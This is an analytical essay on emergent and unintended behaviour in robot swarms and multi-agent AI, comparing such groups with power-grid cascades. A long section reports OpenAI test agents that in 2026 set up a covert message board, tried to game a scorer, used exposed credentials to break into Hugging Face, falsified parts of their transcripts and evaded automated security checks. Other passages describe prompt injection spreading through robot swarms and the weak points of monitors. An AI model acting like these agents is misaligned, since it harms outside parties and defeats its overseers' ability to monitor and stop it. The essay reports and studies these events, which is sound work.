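National Geographic titled its account of the 2009 study *Robots evolve to deceive one another* and wrote that the robots "became more secretive". Floreano and colleagues also use the word "deceptive" in the 2007 paper. The word fits the 2007 result well, because robots followed a light that led them away from food, and the robot that produced the light benefited. In the 2009 study, the main change was that robots turned their lights off near food, which is closer to concealment.

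Neither outcome requires intent. The controller does not represent what another robot believes or will do. Its only memory is a trace of recent contact with food or poison, which fades by half in about 0.7 seconds. The weights stay fixed throughout a robot's life, so the robot cannot learn that a signal misleads others and start using it for that reason.

A strongly negative weight from the food input to the light output would be enough to turn the light off at the food. Robots with such a weight faced less competition, scored more points and left more offspring. An engineer who searched the program would find 30 numbers and no explicit plan to deceive.

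The researchers in both studies kept control, since they could disable the lights or change the selection rule at any time. The misleading signals were harmful only if judged by the colony's score, which the program was not using to choose parents in that case.

### A goal for the group and rewards for its members

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) explains this kind of problem as a combination of two errors. A designer has a goal for the whole group but has to give each member its own reward and a limited view of its surroundings. The first error comes from dividing the goal in this way, because the members' local goals only approximate the group's goal. The second, which can occur in any learning machine, is that each member learns behaviour that only approximately meets its local goal.

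Let $F$ be true when a behaviour meets the specification, and let $\pi_i$ be the behaviour of member $i$. Altmann and colleagues call a property of the group behaviour $\pi$ emergent when

$$F(\pi) \ne F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_N).$$

In the harmful case, every member passes on its own and the group fails.

In one of their examples, two simulated robots are on a grid, in rooms joined by a single narrow door. Each has to reach a target on the other side. A robot loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target, so its best plan is the shortest route. Because the researchers prepared the robots separately, neither plan allows for the other robot.

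Alone, each robot would need about 11 steps and score 39. But the two start at equal distances from the door, so they arrive at the same moment and neither can get through. They stay there until the program stops the run after 30 steps, by which time each has lost 30 points. Neither robot has broken its own rules, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

Altmann and colleagues correct this by making the routes unequal in length. For robots that learn by trial and error, they add a target that sends one robot on a two-step detour when both are equally far away. Both robots then reach their targets in an average of 13 steps. For robots that calculate a route in advance, they increase the penalty for crossing some squares so that the lowest-penalty routes to the door differ in length. This takes 16.8 steps on average.

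Both corrections removed the deadlock, but only after someone had noticed it. Altmann and colleagues therefore add a design step in which engineers run the finished members together and look for unwanted effects. This is sensible, but it finds only the effects that occur during the tests. The adjusted costs also suit one small map, and a warehouse with many doors and robots could jam in far more ways.

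Training the robots together might have been a simpler way to prevent the problem, but this is not always possible when they come from different manufacturers. As the colony selection in Lausanne suggests, a shared reward also does not show which members earned it. Altmann and colleagues describe earlier work that deals with this by comparing the group's result with an estimate of the result without one member's action.

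They acknowledge that their examples are simple and that they assume the designer knows the group's goal accurately. The account fits the Lausanne results in retrospect but does not predict which unwanted behaviour will appear.

### When a language model writes or runs the controls

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can produce text and computer code. Related models also process images or output robot movements. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) describes two ways to use such models in a swarm. The model can be a designer that turns a description of the task into control code for each robot, or an operator that runs on the robot and chooses its next action based on sensor readings and messages.

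People want a certain group behaviour from a swarm but can only program individual robots. Neither use removes this central difficulty of swarm design, which Strobel and colleagues call the micro–macro link problem. They note that these models usually have no training in how individual rules produce group behaviour.

Engineers can read code that a model writes before deployment and test it in simulation. Having the model write new code during a mission lets the swarm adapt to surprises, but nobody can check that code before it runs. Strobel and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot that photographs a loose bolt. Its operator model calls a function for handling the bolt, but no such function exists, so a designer model writes one, distributes it through the swarm and switches off the robot's random search. This may be what the mission needs, but a mistake in the new code could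 reach every robot before anyone saw it.

An operator model is harder to check in advance because its output can vary even for similar inputs. It may also try to use equipment the robot does not have, although this is relatively easy to detect because the command fails. A more serious risk is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it received as information. A compromised robot might be able to reprogram others this way through ordinary messages.

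Strobel and colleagues argue that language also makes a swarm easier to supervise, because people could read the robots' messages and ask the robots about their plans. This is an advantage over a table of weights. But people who can read the messages may still be unable to predict how the group will behave, and a large swarm could produce more text than its operators could follow.

In the worst case, they write, such swarms could lead to a loss of human control. They give no detailed scenario or estimate of how likely this is. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no bodies. They propose safeguards including human supervision, several models on each robot, limits on what a model can access, and a fixed list of permitted commands. For example, a model could have no access to the switch that turns off communications.

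*CommandSwarm (2026)*, a system tested only in simulation, combines a list of permitted actions with checks on the commands people give and the plans the model produces. These checks can block a forbidden action, but they do not rule out harmful combinations of permitted ones. Even two possible actions can produce group behaviour nobody specified, as happened with the one-sensor robots that formed a ring.

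A video that spread online in November 2024 shows a small robot called Erbai entering a showroom in Shanghai, asking larger robots whether they were working overtime, and leading them out of the building. Erbai's maker, a company in Hangzhou, said that it had arranged the test with the company that owned the larger robots, and that its developers had written basic commands such as "go home". It also said that some of the conversation was unscripted, which outsiders cannot check without the robots' programs and records. Because both companies had agreed to the demonstration, the video is not good evidence that Erbai persuaded the other robots to escape.

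### What researchers have tested on real robots

In *GenSwarm*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could program groups of robots. A user describes a task, such as surrounding a moving target, and several models work out the requirements, write the code and review it. Another model checks a video of the simulated robots and suggests corrections. The system succeeded in 81% of 1,000 simulated trials across ten tasks.

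The video check is one of the ways Strobel and colleagues propose to catch unwanted group behaviour. In a separate comparison on six tasks, Ji and colleagues' system succeeded in 74% of trials with the check and 71% without it. With about 600 trials for each version, a difference this small could be due to chance.

The generated code also ran on real ground robots. Writing it took about six minutes, and installing it with its supporting software took about two. The process therefore works from instruction to moving robots, but the paper gives no success rate on hardware. An indoor tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and in the main demonstration a central station assigned each robot its place around the target. The operator could also put all the robots to sleep with one click.

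Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used head-mounted cameras and other sensors to record more than 50 hours of people working together, then trained a model on the recordings for robots that handle shared objects. Each robot ran its own copy of the model, using its own sensors and messages from its neighbours, without a central server. Their paper, *EgoSwarm*, reports success rates on real robots.

The robots succeeded in an average of 72.2% of trials across household, industrial and cable-handling tasks, well above the rates for the comparison methods. The experiment shows that robots can learn to coordinate from examples without anyone writing the coordination rule. But they failed in more than a quarter of trials, and the success rate does not measure whether those failures were harmless or dangerous.

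Computing power has also been an obstacle. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat found in *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) that a flocking simulation needed about 300 times as much computation with a language model as with the usual simple rules. Liu and colleagues' robots show that onboard models are now practical for some tasks, but each robot carried a powerful computer, unlike the cheap robots swarm researchers usually have in mind.

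False information may be worse than missing information. *IndoorR2X (2026)* tested language-model planning for small teams of robots that also received reports from sensors in the building. When the system missed some objects, the robots travelled further but succeeded about as often. Wrong reports about an object's condition reduced success significantly, because the planner could make mistakes it could not undo. Similarly, in the Bristol swarms, a robot that still sent messages but could not move did more harm than a silent one.

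*Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning (2026)* describes a system in which a model plans flight paths and a separate program checks them for conflicts, requesting a new plan when it finds one. Two drones coordinated this way in simulation, and physical tests showed that the planning and checking software could run on real Crazyflies, which are small laboratory drones. The checker looks for predicted collisions, so it would not detect a harmful pattern in which the drones kept a safe distance.

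Another approach limits what a robot can learn. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to adjust a small set of bounded quantities instead of commanding the wheels directly. These include how strongly a target attracts the robot, how far the robots spread out and how readily they change roles. They tested the method in simulation and checked the main behaviours on real e-pucks. Engineers can see from these quantities why the group is spreading out or gathering, which was harder with the 30 weights in Lausanne. But engineers still have to choose the quantities and their limits in advance, so the method is less suited to the unexpected situations for which Strobel and colleagues want language models.

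## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although the agents were software, not robots, the case is relevant to robot groups because the agents coordinated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They found a way to communicate, divided up work and settled on a target that nobody had given them.

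The two fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published the other, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one specified weakness. To prove success, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

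Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could reach the flag through the specified weakness. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of them were. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

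### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, but the environments shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to leave a message asking for ideas. Other agents found the message and added their own. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, according to METR, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this unsanctioned message board.

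The agents developed roles within a day. About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and could use much more computing before its run ended. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

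The agents also invented rules for working together. A shared file could have an "owner", and an agent could call a "hold" on an action or veto it. One agent created an inbox for itself because the main list of messages had grown too long, apparently unaware that another had tried the same idea five hours earlier. Later agents copied the inboxes they saw. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky action, waited about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

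In most of the larger projects, agents looked for a way to fool the program that would score the tasks. Some experiments could ruin an agent's own chance of passing, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One hesitant agent was told that it had no score left to lose and that its result would save hundreds of others. Based on its written reasoning, it appears to have agreed. By contrast, the robots in Lausanne that evolved to mislead their competitors gained points at their group's expense.

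METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They did not simply submit these flags, because they had read the research paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI was not running that check. By METR's account, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack resulted from their mistaken belief about how they would be scored.

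The agents hoped that records stored at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained confidential data from the company's servers, and in the afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

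In under 13 hours, the agents went from one compromised program to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. It said it had found no effect on other customers' models or data.

To study motives, METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR concluded that learning about the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. The agents could already produce their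 flags, which fits METR's explanation better. But the two motives are hard to separate, because most agents expressed both interests and the same records might have served either.

The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. At least one refused to take part for that reason, but most carried on. One of those that carried on justified it by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

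### How certain the findings are

METR's figures for the size of the group are fairly reliable. The investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on it. They are less certain about the agents' motives. Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

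The agents had also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsifications would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI and METR agreed on the seven questions it would address. Six were close to questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It said the report disclosed any removal of information important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI is the main source on both subjects.

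### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since the spring. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first known request to other agents |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents using a message board during ExploitGym; they advise that the test need not stop |
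| 4–6 July | Agent activity knocks the package service offline; OpenAI finds that it has been compromised and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to begin stopping the tests |
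| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations |

Hugging Face acted against the intruders six days before an alert led OpenAI to stop its tests. That alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The companies linked the two attacks when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June is the clearest example, because staff identified the message board and the test behind it two weeks before the attack. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know about the board or understand its significance when they dealt with the outage in early July.

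The repair on 6 July erased the old messages, but two days later the research model's agents found another way to communicate through the same service. The model had trained while agents were using the earlier message board, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised collaboration. Every new agent ran on this model, so deleting the group's means of coordination did not stop new agents from looking for another.

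The largest fall in activity came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. No human decision is known to have caused this. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they do not know what it was. The attack had already shrunk considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

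### Containment and what has happened since

Once OpenAI responded, it was able to stop the agents in stages. It began ending the active tests on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. It reported shutting down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, then found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI has since restricted network access from its research systems, strengthened the isolation of high-risk tests and extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It aims for the monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight, when its staff knew what behaviour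 to look for.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. If this is accurate, detection had improved a great deal since July, but OpenAI still took longer to decide to stop the run than its own plan allowed.

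The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

### Escaped self-organisation or a badly isolated test

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. A reader of the post suggested the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

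Much of the evidence supports the simpler explanation. Some of the tasks were impossible, the supposedly separate environments shared a service, and some safeguards were off. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports that Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent unable to solve a task scored no worse if it was caught cheating than if it admitted failure. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers.

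The agents were pursuing a passing score, not the task they had been set. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds.

Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack, but poor isolation does not explain the division of labour, the recruiters or the veto rules. No person planned these, so the group largely organised itself. It was less decentralised than a robot swarm, because a few coordinators directed much of the work, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool. Still, most of the agents in METR's sample seem to have joined the attack without a direct order.

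The two readings explain different parts of the event. On 13 May a single agent had already used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a missing file, so agents could misuse credentials without a group. The group greatly increased the scale of the behaviour, because it made one agent's discovery available to hundreds. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is therefore only partly reassuring. Applied crudely to the 700 attackers, it would leave seven. Seven agents might never have built a message board, but a single agent was enough to find the credentials.

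California argues that OpenAI ignored warnings and created a foreseeable threat, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Few people could have predicted that a misunderstanding about scoring would lead the agents to attack Hugging Face, but it was much easier to foresee that they would communicate and escape again, since they had done both before the tests resumed on 7 July.

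On either reading this was a loss of control, because the agents did harm before the responsible people knew there was anything to stop. FirstEnergy's operators were in a similar position in 2003, but their alarms had failed, while OpenAI's had worked on 27 June. The agents showed little sign of resisting people. They often evaded automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak evidence that they tried to hide from humans, and some agents that lost access to Hugging Face waited or reported it to the board. Nobody is known to have attempted a deliberate shutdown when the group was at its height, so how it would have responded is unknown.

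## How far the power-grid analogy holds

The comparison between robot groups and power grids began as a point about speed, but it can also support a broader argument:

1. Automated power grids fail through interactions that nobody intended.
2. Groups of robots share the features that cause such failures.
3. Groups of robots can therefore fail in the same way.

Maynard (2015) came close to this argument in *Responsible development of new technologies critical in complex, connected world*. He discussed India's blackout of July 2012, which cut off power to an estimated 600 million people, alongside new technologies that included AI and advanced robotics. He wrote that studying each technology separately would not prevent a collapse, just as studying one transmission line would not have prevented the blackout. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives blackouts as an example of network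 effects, in which a part can work as intended and still contribute to serious harm across the system.

The modest version of the conclusion is that robots can cause harm through their interactions even when none of them is broken. This is true, and the two simulated robots that blocked each other at a doorway show it without the power-grid analogy. A stronger version is that trouble would spread through a robot group much as it spreads through a grid, so engineers could apply the remedies and forecasts used for grids. This version requires robot groups to resemble power grids much more closely than the modest one does.

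### Whether interactions are what makes grids fail

In 2003, relays that followed their settings pushed power onto the remaining lines and spread the blackout. Seth Blumsack, an energy researcher at Penn State University, describes a stranger case in the Christian Science Monitor article *How complexity science can help keep the lights on*. During a blackout in the western United States in the 1990s, a faulty piece of equipment in Wyoming overloaded two others nearby. The next failure was nearly 800 miles away, on the Oregon-Idaho border, and the one after that was in Montana, 400 miles to the east. Each failure had a good explanation, but why they followed that pattern is still unknown.

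Blackouts also have more ordinary causes. *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* attributes India's blackout partly to operator errors, poor policies and market forces. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Perrow describes system accidents, in which small failures combine in ways nobody could have anticipated. In a pure system accident, nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Far more accidents, he writes, start with a preventable component failure.

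The 2003 blackout is an awkward example of a failure caused by unintended interactions. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its lines, its staff had missed repeated warnings, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. Unintended interactions explain how the failure spread from Ohio to New York, but not why it began. The blackout therefore supports the claim that interactions enlarge failures, but not the claim that they are the whole cause.

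### The features that robots and grids share

The analogy is closest in how decisions are made, because grid relays and swarm robots both act automatically on nearby measurements, without information about the whole system.

Common triggers may be a bigger problem for robot fleets than for grids, because relays on different lines often have different settings, while the cars in a fleet run copies of the same program. *System safety engineering* (2014) raised the question of how driverless cars that respond to one another would behave if a jack-knifed truck blocked all three lanes of a motorway. The dark traffic signals in San Francisco showed in part how such cars behave when they meet a different obstacle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that many AI agents will run on a few similar models, which would give apparently separate systems the same weaknesses.

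A system is tightly coupled when its parts affect each other so directly and quickly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. According to Perrow, the signs include steps that cannot be delayed or reordered and little slack in supplies or equipment. The grid is tightly coupled because electricity has to be produced at the moment it is used, as *Keeping the Lights On* (Brown, 2018) explains.

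The power-grid analogy fits robots only in some jobs. A cloakroom robot can wait in a corner without harming the others, and the e-pucks in Bristol moved very slowly. Drones flying close together, however, may have only seconds to react. In *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, Kaloudi and Li use a hypothetical drone swarm to compare four methods of risk analysis. The swarm receives false sensor data, misjudges its own state and then sends its motors the wrong commands. They expect tight coupling to erode the swarm's safety margins and positive feedback to amplify the error.

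In most of the cases, operators were slow or poorly informed. People at FirstEnergy, Waymo and OpenAI all had time to act but lacked information, staff or an understanding of what they were seeing. *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) found that simulated cascades have a latent period, which suggests that operators who act in time could stop most blackouts. The Iberian operators had no time to stop theirs once the voltage cascade had begun.

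Interactions can also go wrong slowly. The Conversation's *Never mind killer robots even the good ones are scarily unpredictable* describes simple editing programs on Wikipedia, some of which undid each other's changes for several years before anyone noticed. Faster reactions would not have helped, because people could have stopped the programs at any time if they had known what was happening.

Some experts expect this problem to grow. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent predicted that people would lose track of millions of interacting AI agents. According to another comment, proper controls on deployed systems could limit the risk of coordinated cyberattacks. Both are opinions about software agents, so they are weak evidence about robots.

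### Electricity, messages and blocked roads

When a power line trips, its load moves to the remaining paths in proportions that engineers can calculate in advance. The load also divides as it spreads, so if ten identical lines take over 100 units from a failed line, each gets 10. But a false message sent to ten robots reaches each of them in full, and each can pass it on.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes research in which a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would be enough. Messages can also change as they spread. In another experiment in the same paper, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. Its accuracy on factual questions about the articles fell from about 96% at first to below 60% by the eighth rewrite.

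Robots can also block each other. A stalled car delays only the vehicles that need that road, so the delay stays local unless the queue reaches the next junction. The delay could not jump 800 miles, as the failures in the western grid did. However, a faulty software update could reach cars in every city at once.

These differences matter because the way failures spread can reverse the right engineering advice. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, tested whether linking a power grid more closely to a communication network makes the grid more fragile. In a simple model, where failure passes between connected points, the safest design had no links between the two networks. In most of the models that included the physics of power flow, closer links made the grid safer. They did harm only in an extreme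 case where a communication failure immediately caused a grid failure.

If using a simple contagion model leads to the wrong decisions about power grids, applying a grid model to robots could easily lead to similar mistakes. The extreme case may have a counterpart in Wuhan, where, by one unconfirmed account, the robotaxis stopped because they lost contact with central servers.

Engineers also have fewer tools for calculating how a swarm will behave than they have for a power grid. In The Engineer's *Hive hopes*, Winfield explains that simulation alone is unreliable because real wheels and gearboxes differ slightly and the surroundings affect robots unpredictably. These small differences even seem to help a swarm organise itself.

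### Machines that learn or pursue goals

A relay responds to the same measurement in the same way until somebody changes its setting. If an engineer blocks it from disconnecting a line, it does not look for another way to do so. OpenAI's agents, whose model had learned to collaborate, lost their first way of communicating when staff removed it, and then found another.

This difference separates simple machines from learning ones, and robots can be either. The Bristol swarm followed a rule about as simple as a relay's, so the grid analogy fits the swarm better than it fits the agents at OpenAI. But grids could change. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents run a power grid and develop their own signals, which people cannot interpret. A minor malfunction then leads to large outages that are hard to diagnose. Such a grid would have more in common with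 the OpenAI agents than with the relays of 2003.

Self-organisation can also make a group more stable. *A General Framework for Complex Network Applications* (2015) contrasts power grids, where losing one important line can black out a region, with flocks and shoals, which adjust continuously and stay together. The Bristol experiments only partly support this, because the rule that kept the swarm together also let a half-broken robot hold it back.

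### What is left after a failure

Relays protect equipment by switching it off, so a cascade of relay trips ends in a blackout. The harm then comes mainly from the loss of power. A robot group may also stop, as the robotaxis did, but it may instead keep moving, building or sending messages, so its failure may not end by itself.

Stopped robots are usually easier to restart than a failed power grid. People can recover the robots one at a time, whereas engineers restoring a grid must keep supply and demand balanced as they reconnect each part.

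Robots are also easier to separate, because each one carries its own battery and computer, while a grid has to stay connected to deliver power. Even so, North America's power system is divided into three large grids, joined only by a few small direct-current links. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reported that the 2003 blackout affected about 10% of the load on the eastern grid and did not affect the other two.

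A section of a grid that breaks away survives only if it can match its generation to its demand, whereas a robot has no such balance to maintain. A swarm may still need a minimum number of members to do its job, as the e-pucks did, so dividing it can make it safe but also leave it too small to do that job.

### How the cases compare

The table includes the South African cannon because it shows that people can lose control of a robot without any group being involved.

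| Case | Were there physical robots? | Did the group organise itself? | Did people lose the ability to stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | No | No; relays affected one another, but no order arose | Yes |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | No | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| San Francisco robotaxis, 2025 | Yes | No | Partly; cars delayed emergency crews |
| Wuhan robotaxis, 2026 | Yes | No | Unclear; passengers were stranded, but police recorded no injuries |
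| Bristol swarms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lausanne signalling robots | Mostly simulated | Yes, through artificial evolution | No |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | No | Largely | Yes |
| South African cannon, 2007 | Yes, one | No | Yes |

No case meets all three conditions, but each pair has occurred, at least in part: robots organised themselves in Bristol, agents organised themselves and escaped control at OpenAI, and people could not stop robots in South Africa.

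The lack of a case that combines all three conditions is only mildly reassuring. Most of the evidence on self-organising robots comes from laboratories and simulations, where the robots can do little damage and a researcher can pick them up or end the run. Few such groups have had the chance to fail in a dangerous place. But the fact that each pair of conditions has occurred does not show that all three are likely to occur together, since a company might not deploy a swarm it could not stop.

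### Which lessons from grids apply to robots

The most useful lesson is to divide a system into parts that can keep working separately. Perrow gives the example of air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once rules kept aircraft further apart and in narrow lanes. Robots could also keep further apart, and groups could exchange only a short list of permitted messages, much as direct-current links between grids limit what passes from one to another. Engineers would then have to test the separation. OpenAI, for example, believed its agents were isolated, but their environments shared a package service.

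Separation does not protect against a shared design error. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends using different underlying models, introducing updates gradually and watching for systems that behave alike. Using different models gives engineers more programs to check, so gradual updates are probably the easier place to start.

Grid operators also know that cutting off some customers early can save the rest of the grid. A robotaxi company could similarly suspend service in one district before requests for help overwhelm its staff. Such decisions are hard to make. Blumsack points out that the 2003 blackout might not have spread so far if the utility had let Cleveland lose power, but its managers would then have had to explain the decision to Ohio's regulators. The task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines.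 Staff who halt a robot fleet because of a false alarm would need similar protection.

It is less clear who should make that decision. Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need fast central decisions, but that people close to the equipment can better understand unexpected interactions. He found no clear solution for systems that need both. A robot group could combine a central stop order with a simple safety monitor on each robot, though these monitors can miss harm done by the group as a whole.

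The N-1 criterion also applies to swarms, but the worst single failure in a swarm may be a robot's partial failure. Engineers would have to test for partial failures as well as for the loss of a shared service, such as a radio network or a remote support centre.

Calculations of how load moves through a power grid do not transfer to robot groups, because messages and traffic jams follow different rules. The assumption that disconnecting a part makes it safe does not transfer either, because a drone that has lost its radio link is still flying among the others, whereas a power line disconnected by a relay carries no power.

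## Why the consequences are hard to predict

Engineers predict how a robot group will behave mainly from simulations, tests and records of past failures, which often leave out the situation that causes harm. Prediction is difficult for several reasons, some of which matter less than people who warn about robot groups tend to claim.

### More robots, more combinations

In *Never mind killer robots* (2017), Taha Yasseri, who studies complex systems at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the bold claim that complexity, and therefore unpredictability, "increases exponentially as you add more and more individuals".

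The number of combinations does grow this way. Suppose each robot can be in one of 10 states, such as waiting, turning or carrying something. A joint state is a complete description of what every robot in the group is doing at one moment. For $N$ robots,

$$\text{pairs} = \frac{N(N-1)}{2}, \qquad \text{joint states} = 10^N.$$

If each robot can be in one of 10 states, a group of 100 robots has 4,950 pairs but $10^{100}$ joint states. A computer that checked a billion joint states a second would take 10 seconds for a group of 10 robots, about 3,000 years for 20, and far longer than the age of the universe for 100.

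Checking every pair is manageable, since each pair has 100 joint states and all the pairs together have 495,000. But some behaviour appears only in larger groups. The e-pucks in Bristol moved towards the beacon only in groups of at least five, so a test of every pair would have missed this behaviour.

Unpredictability does not necessarily grow as fast as the number of joint states. That number is a good reason not to try to test everything, but it is a poor measure of how often a group will surprise people. If 100 robots work in separate rooms and never affect one another, they still have $10^{100}$ joint states, but an engineer who can predict one of them can predict them all. Robots that do interact may never enter most of their joint states. The one-sensor robots could in principle be anywhere and face in any direction, yet under the right conditions they settle into a ring.

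### Whether the Wikipedia bots were fighting

Yasseri's main evidence was a study he had worked on about bots, the simple programs that edit Wikipedia. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts in 13 language editions over the encyclopedia's first ten years. A revert undoes another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the article. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted one another about three times each.

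Bots also make far more edits than people do. Only about 0.2% of bots' edits on English Wikipedia reverted other bots, compared with about 8% of people's edits that reverted other people. Yasseri's essay contrasts efficient German bots with Portuguese ones that conflict more, but the study found no such difference after adjusting for how much the bots edited. The study also suggested that conflict was more likely in editions with fewer bots, which is some evidence against the claim that unpredictability grows with numbers.

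Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, then looked at what the bots were doing when they reverted each other. In one supposed fight, an editor changed the punctuation in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old link to match. Seven months later another editor changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the link again. This counted as one bot reverting another, although both bots were running the same code and doing the same job.

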